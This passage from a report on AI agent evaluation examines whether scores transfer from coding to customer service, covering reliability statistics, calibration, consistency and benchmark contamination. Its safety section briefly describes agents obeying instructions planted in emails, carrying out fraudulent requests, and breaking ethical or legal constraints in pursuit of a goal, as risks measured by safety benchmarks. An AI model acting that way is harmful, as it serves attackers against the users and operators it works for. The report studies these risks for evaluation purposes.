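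The estimate of r is also uncertain. With 20 reference systems and an observed correlation of 0.68, a 95% interval for the true value runs from about 0.34 to 0.86. The forecast for an agent with a source score of 2 could then be anywhere from 0.7 to 1.7, before adding the residual spread.

### Chance error in the source score

An agent that takes the same kind of test twice will rarely get exactly the same score, because the problems differ and its own answers vary. This chance error lowers the correlation with any other test, since luck on coding problems has nothing to do with customer service. If R is the reliability of a test, then

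$$r_{\text{observed}}=r_{\text{true}}\sqrt{R_{\text{source}}\,R_{\text{target}}}$$

Chance error in the source test can weaken the observed correlation only slightly across a wide range of agents but substantially among the best ones. On 500 independent problems, the score of an agent with a true success rate of 97% has a standard deviation of about 0.8 points from chance alone, which is trivial when agents typically differ by 10 points. But if the true success rates of the leading agents have a standard deviation of only 1 point, the test's reliability among those agents is about 0.63. A true correlation of 0.50 with customer service would then appear as 0.40, even if the customer-service test had no chance error.

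If the airline has only the ordinary coding score, the forecast should use the observed r rather than the true correlation. That score contains the same luck that lowered the observed r, so the observed r already accounts for it correctly. A higher r is justified only if the supplier measured this agent more precisely than the reference systems, for example by averaging many runs.

### Whether more tasks help

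More coding problems would reduce the chance error. To find out how much this improves a forecast for other work, an evaluator has to separate chance from the other reasons scores differ. Generalizability theory, which Lee Cronbach and colleagues set out in 1972 for educational and psychological tests, does this by splitting the variation in scores into parts. In its simplest form, the parts are system (some systems are better at everything), test (some tests are harder for every system), system-by-test (some systems do better on particular tests than their general standing would suggest) and chance, which is the variation left over.

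Suppose the variances, in squared percentage points, are 68 for systems, 100 for tests, 25 for system-by-test and 7 for chance. The test variance affects every system equally, so it doesn't change their order or the correlation between tests. Two different tests share only the system variance, so their correlation is 68/(68 + 25 + 7) = 0.68. With an unlimited number of tasks on both tests, the chance variance would disappear and the correlation would rise to 68/93, or 0.73. The residual spread would fall only from 0.73 to 0.68 standard deviations, because most of it came from how well particular systems suit particular tests.

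The test part matters for a level claim. If nobody has run reference systems on the airline's own work, the airline doesn't know how hard that work is, and the variance of 100 adds to the error. The 95% range around the forecast then widens from about 14 points either way to about 24.

Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, applied generalizability theory to about 30,000 runs on the nine benchmarks of the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, and used a second collection of benchmarks as a check. The main data covered 54 models and 13 scaffolds. A scaffold is the software around a model that gives it tools and turns its output into actions. The same model can perform very differently in different scaffolds, so the researchers have to decide whether they are ranking models alone or complete agents, which are models combined with their scaffolds.

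For complete agents, the reliability of the rankings was between 0.94 and 0.99, depending on the benchmark. For the models alone it was between 0.15 and 0.84. A buyer who will use exactly the agent that took the test can trust the ranking on that benchmark, but a buyer who plans to put the same model into other software often can't. The reliability of a model ranking from one benchmark is

$$R=\frac{\sigma^2_{M}}{\sigma^2_{M}+\dfrac{\sigma^2_{IM}}{n_i}+\dfrac{\sigma^2_{MA}}{n_a}+\dfrac{\sigma^2_{e}}{n_i\,n_a}}$$

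Here σ²_M is the variance between models, σ²_IM reflects how well particular models suit particular tasks, σ²_MA reflects how well they suit particular scaffolds, and σ²_e is the remaining variance. The benchmark has n_i tasks, and each model runs in n_a scaffolds. Adding tasks shrinks only the terms divided by n_i. It doesn't shrink the model-by-scaffold term, which therefore limits how reliable the scores can become by adding tasks alone.

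Adding similar tasks to the benchmarks would have made their model rankings only slightly more reliable. Even an infinite number would have raised reliability by at most 0.097. On Online-Mind2Web, a test of using websites, it would have risen from 0.148 to 0.153. Testing on more kinds of work helped much more. Spreading the same total number of tasks over all nine benchmarks raised the projected reliability from about 0.44 to 0.75.

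Hardy and colleagues also checked whether the part of a model's performance that recurs across benchmarks predicts results on tests outside the analysis. One of these was the core set of τ²-bench, a successor to τ-bench. For the six models with results there, a simple average of their leaderboard scores put 10 of the 15 pairs in the right order, while the estimate from generalizability theory put 14 in the right order. Six models is a very small sample, and the leaderboard already included τ-bench's airline tasks, so customer service wasn't new to the analysis. But the other three outside tests also showed improvements.

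The figures for scaffolds are uncertain because each benchmark had results from only two or three scaffolds. The broader conclusion doesn't depend on those figures, since it follows from the formula. If the supplier offers to run another 5,000 coding problems, the airline would learn more from a few hundred tasks spread over several other kinds of work. It should also ask which scaffold produced the 97%, because an agent that edits code and one that rebooks flights may have little in common besides the model.

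### A forecast for languages nobody had tested

The forecasts in *Multilingual GSM-Symbolic* (Enevoldsen, Herchert and colleagues, 2026) covered real models, and the researchers could check them against real results. They started from 100 templates that an earlier project, GSM-Symbolic, had made from school maths problems by letting the names and numbers change. They corrected errors in the templates, had native speakers translate and check them so that they covered 15 languages, and generated 20 versions of each template in each language. The resulting 30,000 questions had the same underlying maths in every language. The researchers tested 46 open models on these questions, counting a model with and without step-by-step reasoning as two.

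To forecast results in Danish, they removed all the Danish scores and fitted their statistical model to the other 14 languages. The forecast combined each AI model's scores in those languages, its size, whether it used reasoning, how much Danish text is on the web, and how much Danish grammar differs from English. They then compared the forecast with the actual Danish scores, and repeated this for each of the other languages.

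The forecast of a language's overall difficulty was off by an average of 3.2 percentage points, and the forecast for a particular model in that language by 6.0 points. The error for a particular model was 39% smaller than the error from using that model's average in the other languages. Predicted and actual scores correlated at 0.96 across all the forecasts.

The errors came mostly from the system-by-test part, which here is model-by-language. Language features explained 92% of the variation in difficulty between languages, but only 23% of the variation in how particular models did in particular languages. Other versions of the statistical model gave similar results, with 16% to 20% for the second figure. So Enevoldsen and colleagues could predict quite well that Marathi would be harder than German, but not which models would have unusual trouble with Marathi.

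Two models of the same size show how large this problem can be. Olmo-3.1-32B-Instruct scored 96.4% in English, and Qwen3-32B with reasoning switched off scored 96.1%. The Qwen model scored 85.5% in Icelandic, its worst language, while the Olmo model scored 19.3% in Estonian. Someone who saw only the English scores would have had no reason to prefer either model. The Olmo family's training data is about 90% English, which would have been a useful warning.

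The largest miss was in the opposite direction. Apertus-70B, a model trained on an unusually multilingual mix of text, scored 23% in English, compared with the 75% predicted from its size and the features of the language. If the errors followed a normal distribution with an average size of 6 points, their standard deviation would be about 7.5 points. A miss of 52 points would then be about seven standard deviations from the mean, which almost never happens in a normal distribution. A buyer who saw only the average error would badly underestimate the risk of a miss this large.

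Forecasting from coding to customer service should be harder than this. The languages differed but the problems were the same, and each forecast used results from 14 source languages, whereas the airline has one source domain and a target with quite different tasks. (Adding results from ten templates in the target language improved the forecasts, but adding only one or two made them worse.)

### The same order at a different level

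The maths study also measured how many problems are needed to rank models reliably and how many to estimate their scores precisely. With 10 of the 100 templates, the order of the models had a rank correlation of 0.96 with the order on the full set, but each model's score in a language had a standard error of 7.3 points. With all 100 templates the standard error was 2.3 points, and halving it would take about 400. The ranking needed so few templates partly because the models ranged from very weak to very strong, and ranking a few leading models would take more.

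More testing can fix that kind of uncertainty, but it won't help when the target domain is easier or harder than the source for every system.

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI agents, defines a system's 50% time horizon as the length of task it completes half the time, with length measured by how long a human expert needs. Most of METR's tasks are in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports similar exponential growth in other domains but different absolute horizons. METR expects horizons to vary by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable tasks.

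Suppose horizons double every four months in both coding and office work, but are always ten times as long in coding. Models then rank in the same order in both domains. But someone who assumes that a model with a ten-hour horizon in coding can also do ten-hour office tasks overestimates its office horizon by a factor of ten. At that pace, office work is about 13 months behind coding.

The gap can be large even for simple work on a computer. Epoch AI's *Where is my ten minute AGI* gives the example of OSWorld, a set of everyday computer tasks that take people about two minutes. People completed about 73% of them. The best systems of the time completed a little over 40%, although their horizons for software tasks were far longer than two minutes. Those scores are now old, but they show why a horizon from one domain is a poor guide to the level in another. METR also found that agents did worse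 on messier tasks, and customer service is messier than most programming tests. It found that agents did much worse when people judged the work as a whole instead of relying on automatic checks.

The ARC-AGI tests show how far apart scores can be even when two tests come from the same organisation and have similar aims. In ARC-AGI-2, a system sees a few examples of coloured grids before and after a change, and must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes the successor to ARC-AGI-2, a set of simple games without instructions in which the player has to discover the controls, the rules and even the goal. People with no special training can solve both tests.

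In spring 2026 the same models did well on one and almost completely failed the other.

| Model | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 85.0% | 0.43% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 77.1% | 0.40% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 75.8% | 0.18% |
| GPT-5.4 | 73.3% | 0.20% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 69.2% | 0.50% |

The ARC-AGI-3 scores are from the foundation's paper and ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*. The ARC-AGI-2 scores are less certain because they come from sites that collect results from elsewhere. AI Stats' *ARC AGI 2* lists four of them, and There's AI For That's *ARC-AGI-2* lists the self-reported GPT-5.5 score. AIGazine's *GPT-5.4 Models Lead ARC-AGI-2 Performance Rankings* gives 74.0% for GPT-5.4 instead of 73.3%, but differences of that size don't matter when the gap is about 70 points or more.

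The two benchmarks also rank the models differently. The rank correlation between the two columns is −0.1, and the model with the lowest score on ARC-AGI-2 has the highest on ARC-AGI-3. But every model scores below 1% on ARC-AGI-3, so a little progress in one or two games is enough to change the order. The low correlation is therefore not evidence that the two abilities are unrelated.

Part of the gap comes from the scoring. ARC-AGI-2 counts solved puzzles, whereas ARC-AGI-3 divides the number of actions a good human player takes by the number the system takes, and squares the result. A system that needs 100 actions for a level that takes a person 10 gets 1% for that level. Later levels also count for more, so a system that finishes only the first of five levels can't get more than 6.7% for that game. A system that scores 0.5% may therefore have made more progress than the score suggests,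 though it is unlikely to be competent.

The low ARC-AGI-3 scores soon rose. Claude Opus 4.8 reached 1.5% around the start of June, according to Backlist's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3* (2026). In September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on its Standard harness, a minimal scaffold used for all developers' models. With a scaffold that also preserved the model's reasoning between moves and condensed long histories, GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9%.

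A forecast based on the five spring models would have missed Astra's 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3. Their scores average 0.34%, with a standard deviation of 0.14 points, which puts Astra more than 400 standard deviations above their average. No value of r could have corrected the forecast, because the spring models were not a sample from any population that included Astra. When all the reference systems score near the bottom of the target test, their scores can show that the test is currently hard, but they give almost no information about how a much stronger system will do.

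The two Astra scores also differ by 37 points for the same model on the same games. A scaffold's effect can be just as large for a weaker model and vary from one game to the next. In early tests for *ARC-AGI-3*, researchers built scaffolds around a few of the public games and then tried them on others. With one such scaffold, Claude Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% on a version of one game but still scored 0% on another.

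## Which dimensions of performance carry over

"Reliability" can mean at least four things in AI evaluation, and a supplier who calls an agent reliable may mean any of them. Score reliability is how little chance affects a test's scores. Run-to-run consistency is how often an agent gets the same outcome on repeated runs of a task. Forecasters use the word for the part of the Brier score that measures calibration, which is how well stated confidence matches the actual rate of success. Rabanser and colleagues use it for an average of consistency, the quality of an agent's confidence and its tolerance of small changes to a task.

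Score reliability describes a test, while the other three describe an agent. An airline may know how accurate, consistent and well calibrated its agent was at coding, and want to know which of these properties to expect in customer service. If the agent is well calibrated there too, for example, it could pass a conversation to a person when it is likely to be wrong.

### Calibration and discrimination

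The Brier score is the average squared difference between the probability a forecaster states and the outcome, with 1 for success and 0 for failure. Lower is better, and saying 50% every time always gives 0.25. If an evaluator groups tasks by the confidence the agent stated, the score splits into three parts:

$$\text{Brier}=\underbrace{\sum_k w_k(p_k-\bar y_k)^2}_{\text{reliability}}-\underbrace{\sum_k w_k(\bar y_k-\bar y)^2}_{\text{resolution}}+\underbrace{\bar y(1-\bar y)}_{\text{uncertainty}}$$

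Here w_k is the share of tasks in group k, p_k is the confidence the agent stated for them, ȳ_k is its success rate on them, and ȳ is its overall success rate.

Suppose the agent says 80% for three tasks and succeeds at all of them, then says 40% for two more and succeeds at one. The five squared errors are 0.04, 0.04, 0.04, 0.36 and 0.16, so the Brier score is 0.128. The overall success rate is 80%, and the three parts are:

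- reliability: 0.6 × (0.8 − 1)² + 0.4 × (0.4 − 0.5)² = 0.028
- resolution: 0.6 × (1 − 0.8)² + 0.4 × (0.5 − 0.8)² = 0.060
- uncertainty: 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.160

The reliability term measures calibration error, so lower values are better despite its name. Resolution measures discrimination, or how well the agent's confidence separates its successes from its failures, so higher values are better. Uncertainty depends only on the overall success rate.

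Suppose someone converts every 80% into 100% and every 40% into 50%. The reliability term falls to zero and the Brier score to 0.100, but the resolution is still 0.060. Anyone with a record of outcomes can repair calibration this way. Relabelling cannot raise the resolution, because the agent would have to distinguish between tasks to which it now assigns the same confidence. An agent that assigns 80% confidence every time and succeeds 80% of the time is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help the airline choose which conversations to hand to a person.

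Rabanser and colleagues score calibration and discrimination separately. Their calibration score is 1 minus the average gap between confidence and success rate. Their discrimination score is the fraction of all pairs of one success and one failure in which the success had the higher confidence. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect discrimination gives 1.

### Why dependability might carry over better than skill

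Checking a result before reporting it, rereading the instructions and admitting doubt are useful in almost any task, whereas knowing Python is little help in rebooking a passenger. If training gives an agent these habits across tasks, a dependable coder should also be a dependable customer-service agent, even if it is less skilled at the new work. Consistency, calibration and safety would then carry over better than accuracy.

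Research on people gives this argument some support. In 1991 the psychologists Murray Barrick and Michael Mount combined 117 studies of personality and job performance. Conscientiousness, the tendency to be careful, organised and persistent, predicted performance in all five occupational groups they examined, including police officers, managers and salespeople. After they corrected for measurement error and the narrow range of people who get hired, their estimated correlations ranged only from 0.20 to 0.23 across the groups. In 2022 Paul Sackett and colleagues argued that researchers had often corrected such figures too much. Their revised estimates were 0.19 for conscientiousness and 0.31 for tests of cognitive ability, which earlier work had put at 0.51.

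The link is therefore steady across occupations but weak, since a correlation of 0.19 accounts for less than 4% of the variation in performance. These studies compare a personality score with performance in a job, so they show that carefulness helps a little almost everywhere, but not that a person who is careful in one job will be equally careful in the next.

However, an agent's apparent habit of checking its work may come from the tools and the structure of the task. A coding agent can run the tests and read the error messages, so it has both a reason and a means to check its work. A customer-service agent that refunds the wrong fare gets no such error message.

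Experiments with CORE-Bench support this. In this benchmark, an agent receives the code and data behind a published paper and has to reproduce one of its results. Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Life After Benchmark Saturation*, ran the same models in different scaffolds. Claude Opus 4.5 took its answer from a picture of a chart in 3% of runs with one scaffold and 62% with another. For GPT-5.4, the figures were 1% and 56%.

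Scaffolds also differed in how agents handled broken code. Agents tried to fix the specific fault 82% of the time with Codex CLI and 49% of the time with CORE-Agent. These fixes succeeded 95% of the time, compared with 68% for rewriting the program from scratch. Some of that difference may arise because agents rewrite the hardest cases, but it was about as large on the tasks where Nadgir and colleagues saw both approaches. The useful habit of fixing the specific fault thus depended heavily on the software around the model, which an airline changes when it puts a good coding model into a customer-service scaffold.

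### Consistency

Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on two very different benchmarks. GAIA has 165 questions that require an agent to browse the web, handle files and reason in several steps. They also used 26 of τ-bench's airline customer-service tasks, which other researchers had checked for errors. Each agent attempted every task five times under the same conditions. In further runs, the researchers reworded the instructions, changed the format of the data or made tools fail.

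Their formula for outcome consistency is

$$\text{consistency}=1-\frac{4}{T}\sum_{t}\hat p_t\,(1-\hat p_t)$$

where T is the number of tasks and p̂_t is the share of runs in which the agent succeeded at task t. If an agent succeeds at three tasks in five, four and zero of its five runs, the tasks score 1, 0.36 and 1, and its consistency is 0.79. An agent that always fails a task is perfectly consistent on it. An agent that succeeded at random half the time would average 0.20 and not zero, because five runs cannot split evenly.

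Outcome consistency was low for all the models, and it improved less than accuracy did. Agents tended to take the same types of action each time but in a different order. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models have more ways to solve a task and so vary more from run to run.

Overall reliability, which averages several dimensions, rose moderately on τ-bench over the two years but barely at all on GAIA. According to Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, a website with the same team's results, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable on GAIA than their predecessors. One likely reason is that τ-bench offers a fixed set of tools in a closed simulation, while an agent on GAIA has to cope with the open web. If so, reliability depends partly on the environment. It is somewhat reassuring that the airline's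 booking system is more like τ-bench.

These trends over time don't show whether the most consistent agents on GAIA are also the most consistent on τ-bench. Readers can't calculate that correlation from the tracker's leaderboard, which has only one figure per agent for each dimension. Princeton does note that an agent's scores on a dimension vary substantially between the two benchmarks.

The leaderboard is more useful for judging how well accuracy predicts the other dimensions on the same tasks. The correlations below compare the 15 agents' ranking by accuracy with their ranking on each of the other scores. They were calculated for this report from the published figures, and Princeton does not report them.

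| Dimension | Rank correlation with accuracy |
|---|---|
| Calibration | 0.85 |
| Keeping to the rules | 0.84 |
| Outcome consistency | 0.57 |
| Discrimination | 0.42 |
| Mildness of violations | 0.39 |
| Tolerance of reworded instructions | 0.15 |

With 15 agents, a correlation below about 0.5 could easily be due to chance. The agents' accuracy also ranges from 17% to 80%, and this spread inflates the larger correlations, just as mixing old and new models inflates correlations between capability tests. Even so, the differences between the rows are large. The most accurate agent, at 80.0%, is tied for the lowest discrimination score, 0.54, which is barely better than guessing.

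The correlation between accuracy and consistency comes almost entirely from the four most accurate agents, which are also the four most consistent. Among the other 11, the rank correlation is −0.07. The least accurate agent has the fifth-highest consistency because it fails so consistently.

An agent with a very high success rate has high consistency partly because of how the formula works. For a given average success rate, consistency is lowest when the agent has the same success rate on every task. An agent that succeeds in 97% of coding runs must therefore have a consistency of at least 1 − 4 × 0.97 × 0.03, or 0.88. If its success rate falls to 74% in customer service, as in the airline's invented trial, the minimum falls to 0.23. The agent's high consistency in coding doesn't assure consistency in customer service, since any agent with a 97% success rate in coding would have a consistency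 of at least 0.88 there.

On CORE-Bench, Nadgir and colleagues ran five agents five more times each, and the most accurate agent was also the most consistent. But the agents succeeded in 93% of runs on average, which by itself guarantees a high consistency score, and five agents are too few to show much more.

Tolerance of small changes carried over in some respects but not others. Almost all the models in the study by Rabanser and colleagues coped well with failing tools and altered data formats on both benchmarks. Rewording the instructions did little harm to most leading models on τ-bench but caused pronounced drops for several on GAIA. In customer service, a slightly misread request still leads to one of a few possible actions. On the open web, it can send the agent on a different search, and each later step builds on the mistake. An agent that handles rewording well in a tightly structured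 domain may not do so in a looser one.

### Stated confidence

Calibration seems the most likely to carry over. It improved in recent models on both τ-bench and GAIA, and Anthropic's Claude models were among the best calibrated on each. Discrimination improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA, where it got worse in some of the newest models.

Part of the improvement in calibration may come from accuracy alone. Suppose an agent reports 90% confidence after every task. If its accuracy rises from 50% to 85%, the gap between confidence and success shrinks from 40 points to 5, and the agent appears much better calibrated even though its reported confidence hasn't changed. This would also help explain the correlation of 0.85 between calibration and accuracy. The same effect makes calibration look worse when an agent moves to harder work. If the airline's agent reports 95% confidence in both domains,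 its calibration error will be 2 points in coding, where it succeeds 97% of the time, and 21 points in customer service, where it succeeds 74% of the time.

The level of calibration differed greatly between the two benchmarks. Every agent was overconfident on τ-bench, most severely so. The agents were noticeably better calibrated on GAIA, where Claude Opus 4.7 was consistently underconfident. An airline that had seen only Opus 4.7's GAIA results would have expected it to hand over too many conversations, but it was more likely to hand over too few.

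Discrimination also changed from one benchmark to the other. On GAIA, most agents could raise their accuracy somewhat by declining the tasks they were least sure of, and GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.5 did this particularly well. On τ-bench's customer-service tasks, only Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.7 could do it, and only modestly, while the confidence of GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Flash was little help. The estimates for individual models are rough because there were only 26 customer-service tasks, and the researchers used only one scaffold for each benchmark.

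On CORE-Bench, the five agents were underconfident instead. They succeeded in 93% of runs but put their chances of success at 32% on average. None was clearly better than guessing at telling its right answers from its wrong ones. Their confidence fell as the number of failed commands rose, but that number was unrelated to whether they got the right answer.

GPT-5.2 was in both studies, and it was overconfident in customer service but far too pessimistic when reproducing research. The different scaffolds may explain some of the reversal. The agents may also judge their performance by the errors they see while working. Running old research code can produce many error messages even when the reproduction is going well, while a customer-service conversation can go wrong without producing any.

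Accuracy carried over better. Nadgir and colleagues added 19 tasks, mostly from physics, engineering and economics, to the original 39 from computer science, medicine and social science. Twelve versions of the Codex CLI agent averaged 94% on the original tasks and 91% on the new ones. Their ranking hardly carried over, with a rank correlation of 0.07 calculated from the published scores. The agents scored so close together, and each of the 19 new tasks affected the scores so much, that chance could have produced most of the differences. Accuracy rankings are usually easier to predict than accuracy levels, but here the level was easier to predict because only the academic field changed and the work stayed the same.

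Biology allows a cleaner comparison of confidence across domains because the task format can stay fixed. In *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?*, Igoe, Grand and colleagues (2026) gave models a hypothesis and the results of related experiments, and asked for the probability that the hypothesis was true. The hypotheses came from three areas: how drugs change gene activity in cancer cells, which genes those cells need to survive, and which genetic variants are associated with which human traits. Each area had 2,000 test cases, and the hypothesis was true in half of them.

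Claude Opus 5's average calibration error was 33 points for drug effects, 31 for essential genes and only 8 for genetic variants. GPT-5.6 Sol's errors were 33, 27 and 18 points. A test on genetic variants alone would have made Opus 5 look quite well calibrated in biology.

Discrimination was more stable in that both Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol separated true from false hypotheses better than the smaller Qwen3 model did in all three areas, though the margin for drug effects was small. General ability would produce this pattern, but three models are too few to show that it did.

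### Confidence learned in one domain and used in another

The comparisons so far concern predictive transfer. Two studies tested training transfer instead, by training a system to estimate probabilities in some domains and measuring whether this helped in a domain left out of the training.

Igoe and colleagues trained a version of Qwen3 to judge hypotheses in two of three areas of biology and tested it on the third. They expressed its gain over the untrained model as a percentage of the gain from training on all three areas, so 100% means that the model did as well as if its training had included the third area.

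| Area left out of training | Gain kept in reliability term | Gain kept in resolution | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug effects | 86% | 10% | 0.254 |
| Essential genes | 64% | 0% | 0.234 |
| Genetic variants | 58% | −7% | 0.299 |

Calibration carried over well, but discrimination did not. The system learned how confident to be in general, but not how to tell which hypotheses were likely to be true in an unfamiliar area. For genetic variants, resolution was slightly worse with the training than without it.

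But the calibration result is weaker evidence than it appears. By design, half of the hypotheses in every area were true, so a system could improve its calibration in any area just by learning to stay near 50%. A forecaster that always said 50% would have a reliability term of zero and would count as keeping between 103% and 110% of the gain. Its Brier score would be 0.25, better than the trained system's in two of the three areas. An airline cannot count on success rates matching in this way, since its agent may succeed far more or less often in customer service than in coding.

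When the success rate changes, the pattern can reverse. In *Agentic Confidence Calibration*, Zhang, Xiong and Wu (2026) trained a small separate model, a calibrator, to estimate an agent's chance of success without changing the agent. The calibrator uses up to 48 measurements of the probabilities that the agent's language model assigned to its own words, such as how much they varied within a step and how they changed between steps. Zhang and colleagues trained the calibrator on one set of questions and applied it unchanged to others.

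| Calibrator trained on | Applied to | Calibration error | Error if trained on the target | Discrimination | Discrimination if trained on the target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA | HotpotQA | 0.070 | 0.082 | 0.732 | 0.729 |
| SimpleQA | GPQA | 0.304 | 0.102 | 0.629 | 0.706 |
| MMLU-Pro | StrategyQA | 0.028 | 0.055 | 0.689 | 0.665 |
| MMLU-Pro | Humanity's Last Exam | 0.504 | 0.031 | 0.645 | 0.644 |
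| Seven datasets | GAIA | 0.118 | 0.142 | 0.647 | 0.686 |

A calibrator trained on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, did as well as one trained on HotpotQA when both were tested on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining several facts. On GPQA, a test of graduate-level science, the SimpleQA calibrator was badly calibrated and discriminated less well between correct and incorrect answers. Transfer didn't depend only on subject matter, since a calibrator trained on the multiple-choice questions of MMLU-Pro did well on StrategyQA, which covers different material but also calls for very short answers.

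Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard expert questions, produced the opposite of the biology result. The MMLU-Pro calibrator discriminated as well as one trained on the exam itself, but its probabilities were off by 50 points on average. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to a different style of reasoning. A simpler explanation is that the agent succeeded much less often on these questions, so a calibrator trained on easier ones overestimated every answer's chance of being correct. Adding the same amount to every probability ruins calibration but keeps the answers in the same order, so it doesn't affect discrimination.

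Both results make sense if calibration depends mainly on the success rate and discrimination on the cues available. In biology, the success rate stayed the same, but the system needed facts about genes that it had not learned. The calibrator used signs of hesitation, which seem to mean much the same thing on many kinds of question. Training it on seven datasets together gave the lowest calibration error on GAIA, lower than training on GAIA itself, though training on GAIA gave better discrimination. Mixing domains probably keeps the calibrator from learning the success rate of any one of them.

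A model's calibration can easily worsen when the work gets harder, but it is also easy to repair, and an airline can do this without training the model. Igoe and colleagues adjusted each model's probabilities with a two-parameter formula fitted to known outcomes in each area. The calibration error of the untrained models fell by a factor of 5 to 11, while discrimination hardly changed. An airline would need outcomes from the target domain to make this adjustment and couldn't use a coding record instead.

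### Safety

A coding score would be most useful if it could predict safety, because severe failures do so much harm when they are discovered in use. The figures from Princeton appear encouraging, with a rank correlation of 0.84 between accuracy and following the rules. Rabanser and colleagues found that the newest models broke the rules much less often than older ones.

In the study's customer-service tasks, the most common violation was getting an amount of money wrong, such as refunding too much. This reflects a lack of competence as much as a lack of caution, so a more accurate agent will do it less. The study tested whether agents harmed anyone while carrying out ordinary requests and excluded deliberate attacks. It used a language model, GPT-4o, to identify violations.

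An agent can also cause harm by doing what a fraudulent customer asks or by obeying a hidden instruction in an email. Greater skill doesn't prevent this kind of harm and could make it worse. Li, Fung and colleagues (2026), in *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents*, tested 12 models on four benchmarks that cover three such risks: carrying out harmful requests, obeying instructions that an attacker has planted in the data, and breaking ethical or legal constraints in pursuit of a goal.

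Li and colleagues used Kendall's W to measure how far the benchmarks agreed on the order of the models. The calculation starts by adding up each model's ranks on all the benchmarks. The more the benchmarks agree, the further apart these totals are, because the same models keep ranking near the top or the bottom. W is the variance of the totals divided by the largest variance possible, so it is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 when every model has the same total.

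Li and colleagues got a W of 0.10. Four random orders would give 0.25 on average, so the benchmarks agreed less than expected by chance. This W corresponds to an average rank correlation between pairs of benchmarks of (4 × 0.10 − 1)/3, or −0.20. The p-value was 0.94, so random orders would agree at least this well 94% of the time. There is therefore no evidence of a common order, and no good evidence that models safe in one way are unsafe in another.

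Twelve models are a small sample, but an average correlation of roughly 0.26 would have been statistically significant, so a link as strong as the ones between capability tests would almost certainly have shown up. The larger limitation is that the benchmarks measure different harms. Refusing to write a phishing email and ignoring a planted instruction may have little to do with each other even within one domain. The comparison therefore cannot rule out that a model that refuses harmful requests in coding would refuse them just as firmly in customer service. It does show that a good result on one of these benchmarks cannot be used to certify a model as safe in general, which fits the conflicting results that Desai and colleagues found among chatbot tests with the same safety label.

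Research on emotional support suggests that how a model treats people can also change in unexpected ways. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior — and Would Our Instruments Tell Us?*, scored 49 models on how they talk to people who are grieving, lonely or in difficulty. The leading models did worst on knowing when not to give advice. Scores on this dimension fell by 2.44 points on a ten-point scale from GPT-4.1 to GPT-5, while the average across nine dimensions fell by only 0.32. Telling GPT-5 to listen and not try to solve the problem raised its score on this dimension by 3.46 points, to above GPT-4.1's usual level.

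The newer model evidently still had the ability but didn't use it by default. Coding may even encourage the wrong habit, since a programmer who reports a bug usually wants it fixed, while some upset passengers first want someone to acknowledge what happened. The evidence is weak, however, because other language models did the scoring, and they agreed only modestly with people's own ratings of similar conversations. Of the six most recent releases compared, only GPT-5 got worse at holding back advice, so the study doesn't show a general conflict between capability and restraint.

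### The dimensions compared

The table below shows how far an airline could rely on each property carrying over from coding to customer service. The strength ratings are judgements based on small, varied studies, none of which tested that exact pair of domains.

| Dimension | Main evidence | Strength of carry-over |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Epoch AI's median rank correlation of 0.68 between capability tests in different categories | Strong for ranking a wide range of systems, weaker among similar ones, and poor for level unless the work is much the same |
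| Run-to-run consistency | Rabanser and colleagues: moderate gains in overall reliability on τ-bench, hardly any on GAIA, and smaller models often as consistent | Weak; high consistency in the source may only reflect high accuracy there |
| Tolerance of faults and rewording | Rabanser and colleagues: faults well tolerated on both benchmarks, rewording mainly on τ-bench | Fairly strong for faults, weak for rewording |
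| Calibration | Better in new models on both benchmarks, but GPT-5.2 was overconfident on τ-bench and underconfident on CORE-Bench | Moderate for ranking, weak for level; a record of outcomes in the target can repair it |
| Discrimination | GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Flash did well on GAIA but not on τ-bench; results on training transfer conflict | Weak and unpredictable |
| Avoiding harmful mistakes in ordinary tasks | Rank correlation of 0.84 with accuracy in Princeton's figures, with no figures for each benchmark | Probably moderate, to the extent that skill carries over |
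| Resisting misuse and manipulation | Li and colleagues: W of 0.10 across four benchmarks | None found between different harms; unknown for the same harm in a new domain |
| Restraint in giving advice | Huang and colleagues: one sharp fall between generations, which an instruction reversed | Uncertain |

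## Checking what raised the source score

The airline's forecast assumes that the agent reached 97% in coding the same way the reference systems reached their scores. The forecast will be too high if the supplier trained its agent harder on coding than other developers trained theirs, and too low if it trained its agent less. So the airline needs to know how this agent's training differed from that of the reference systems.

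### Leaked questions and practised tasks

Test questions can leak into training data because developers train language models on text from across the web, including published benchmarks and discussions of their answers. The problems in SWE-bench Verified come from public open-source projects, so the programmers' fixes were online before the benchmark existed. A model trained on a fix may be able to reproduce it without solving the problem.

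Suppose an agent can solve 77% of coding problems, the average for the reference agents in the earlier example, but has memorised the answers to 40% of the test. It gets all of those right and 77% of the rest, so it scores 86%, which is 0.92 standard deviations above average. With a correlation of 0.68, this score raises the forecast for customer service from 65% to 71%, and the whole increase comes from the memorised answers.

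An evaluator can check for a leak by comparing the agent's results on older problems with its results on problems of similar difficulty published after its training data ended. A much lower score on the newer problems suggests memorisation. If there are no newer problems, the evaluator can change the names, numbers and wording of the old ones and retest the agent.

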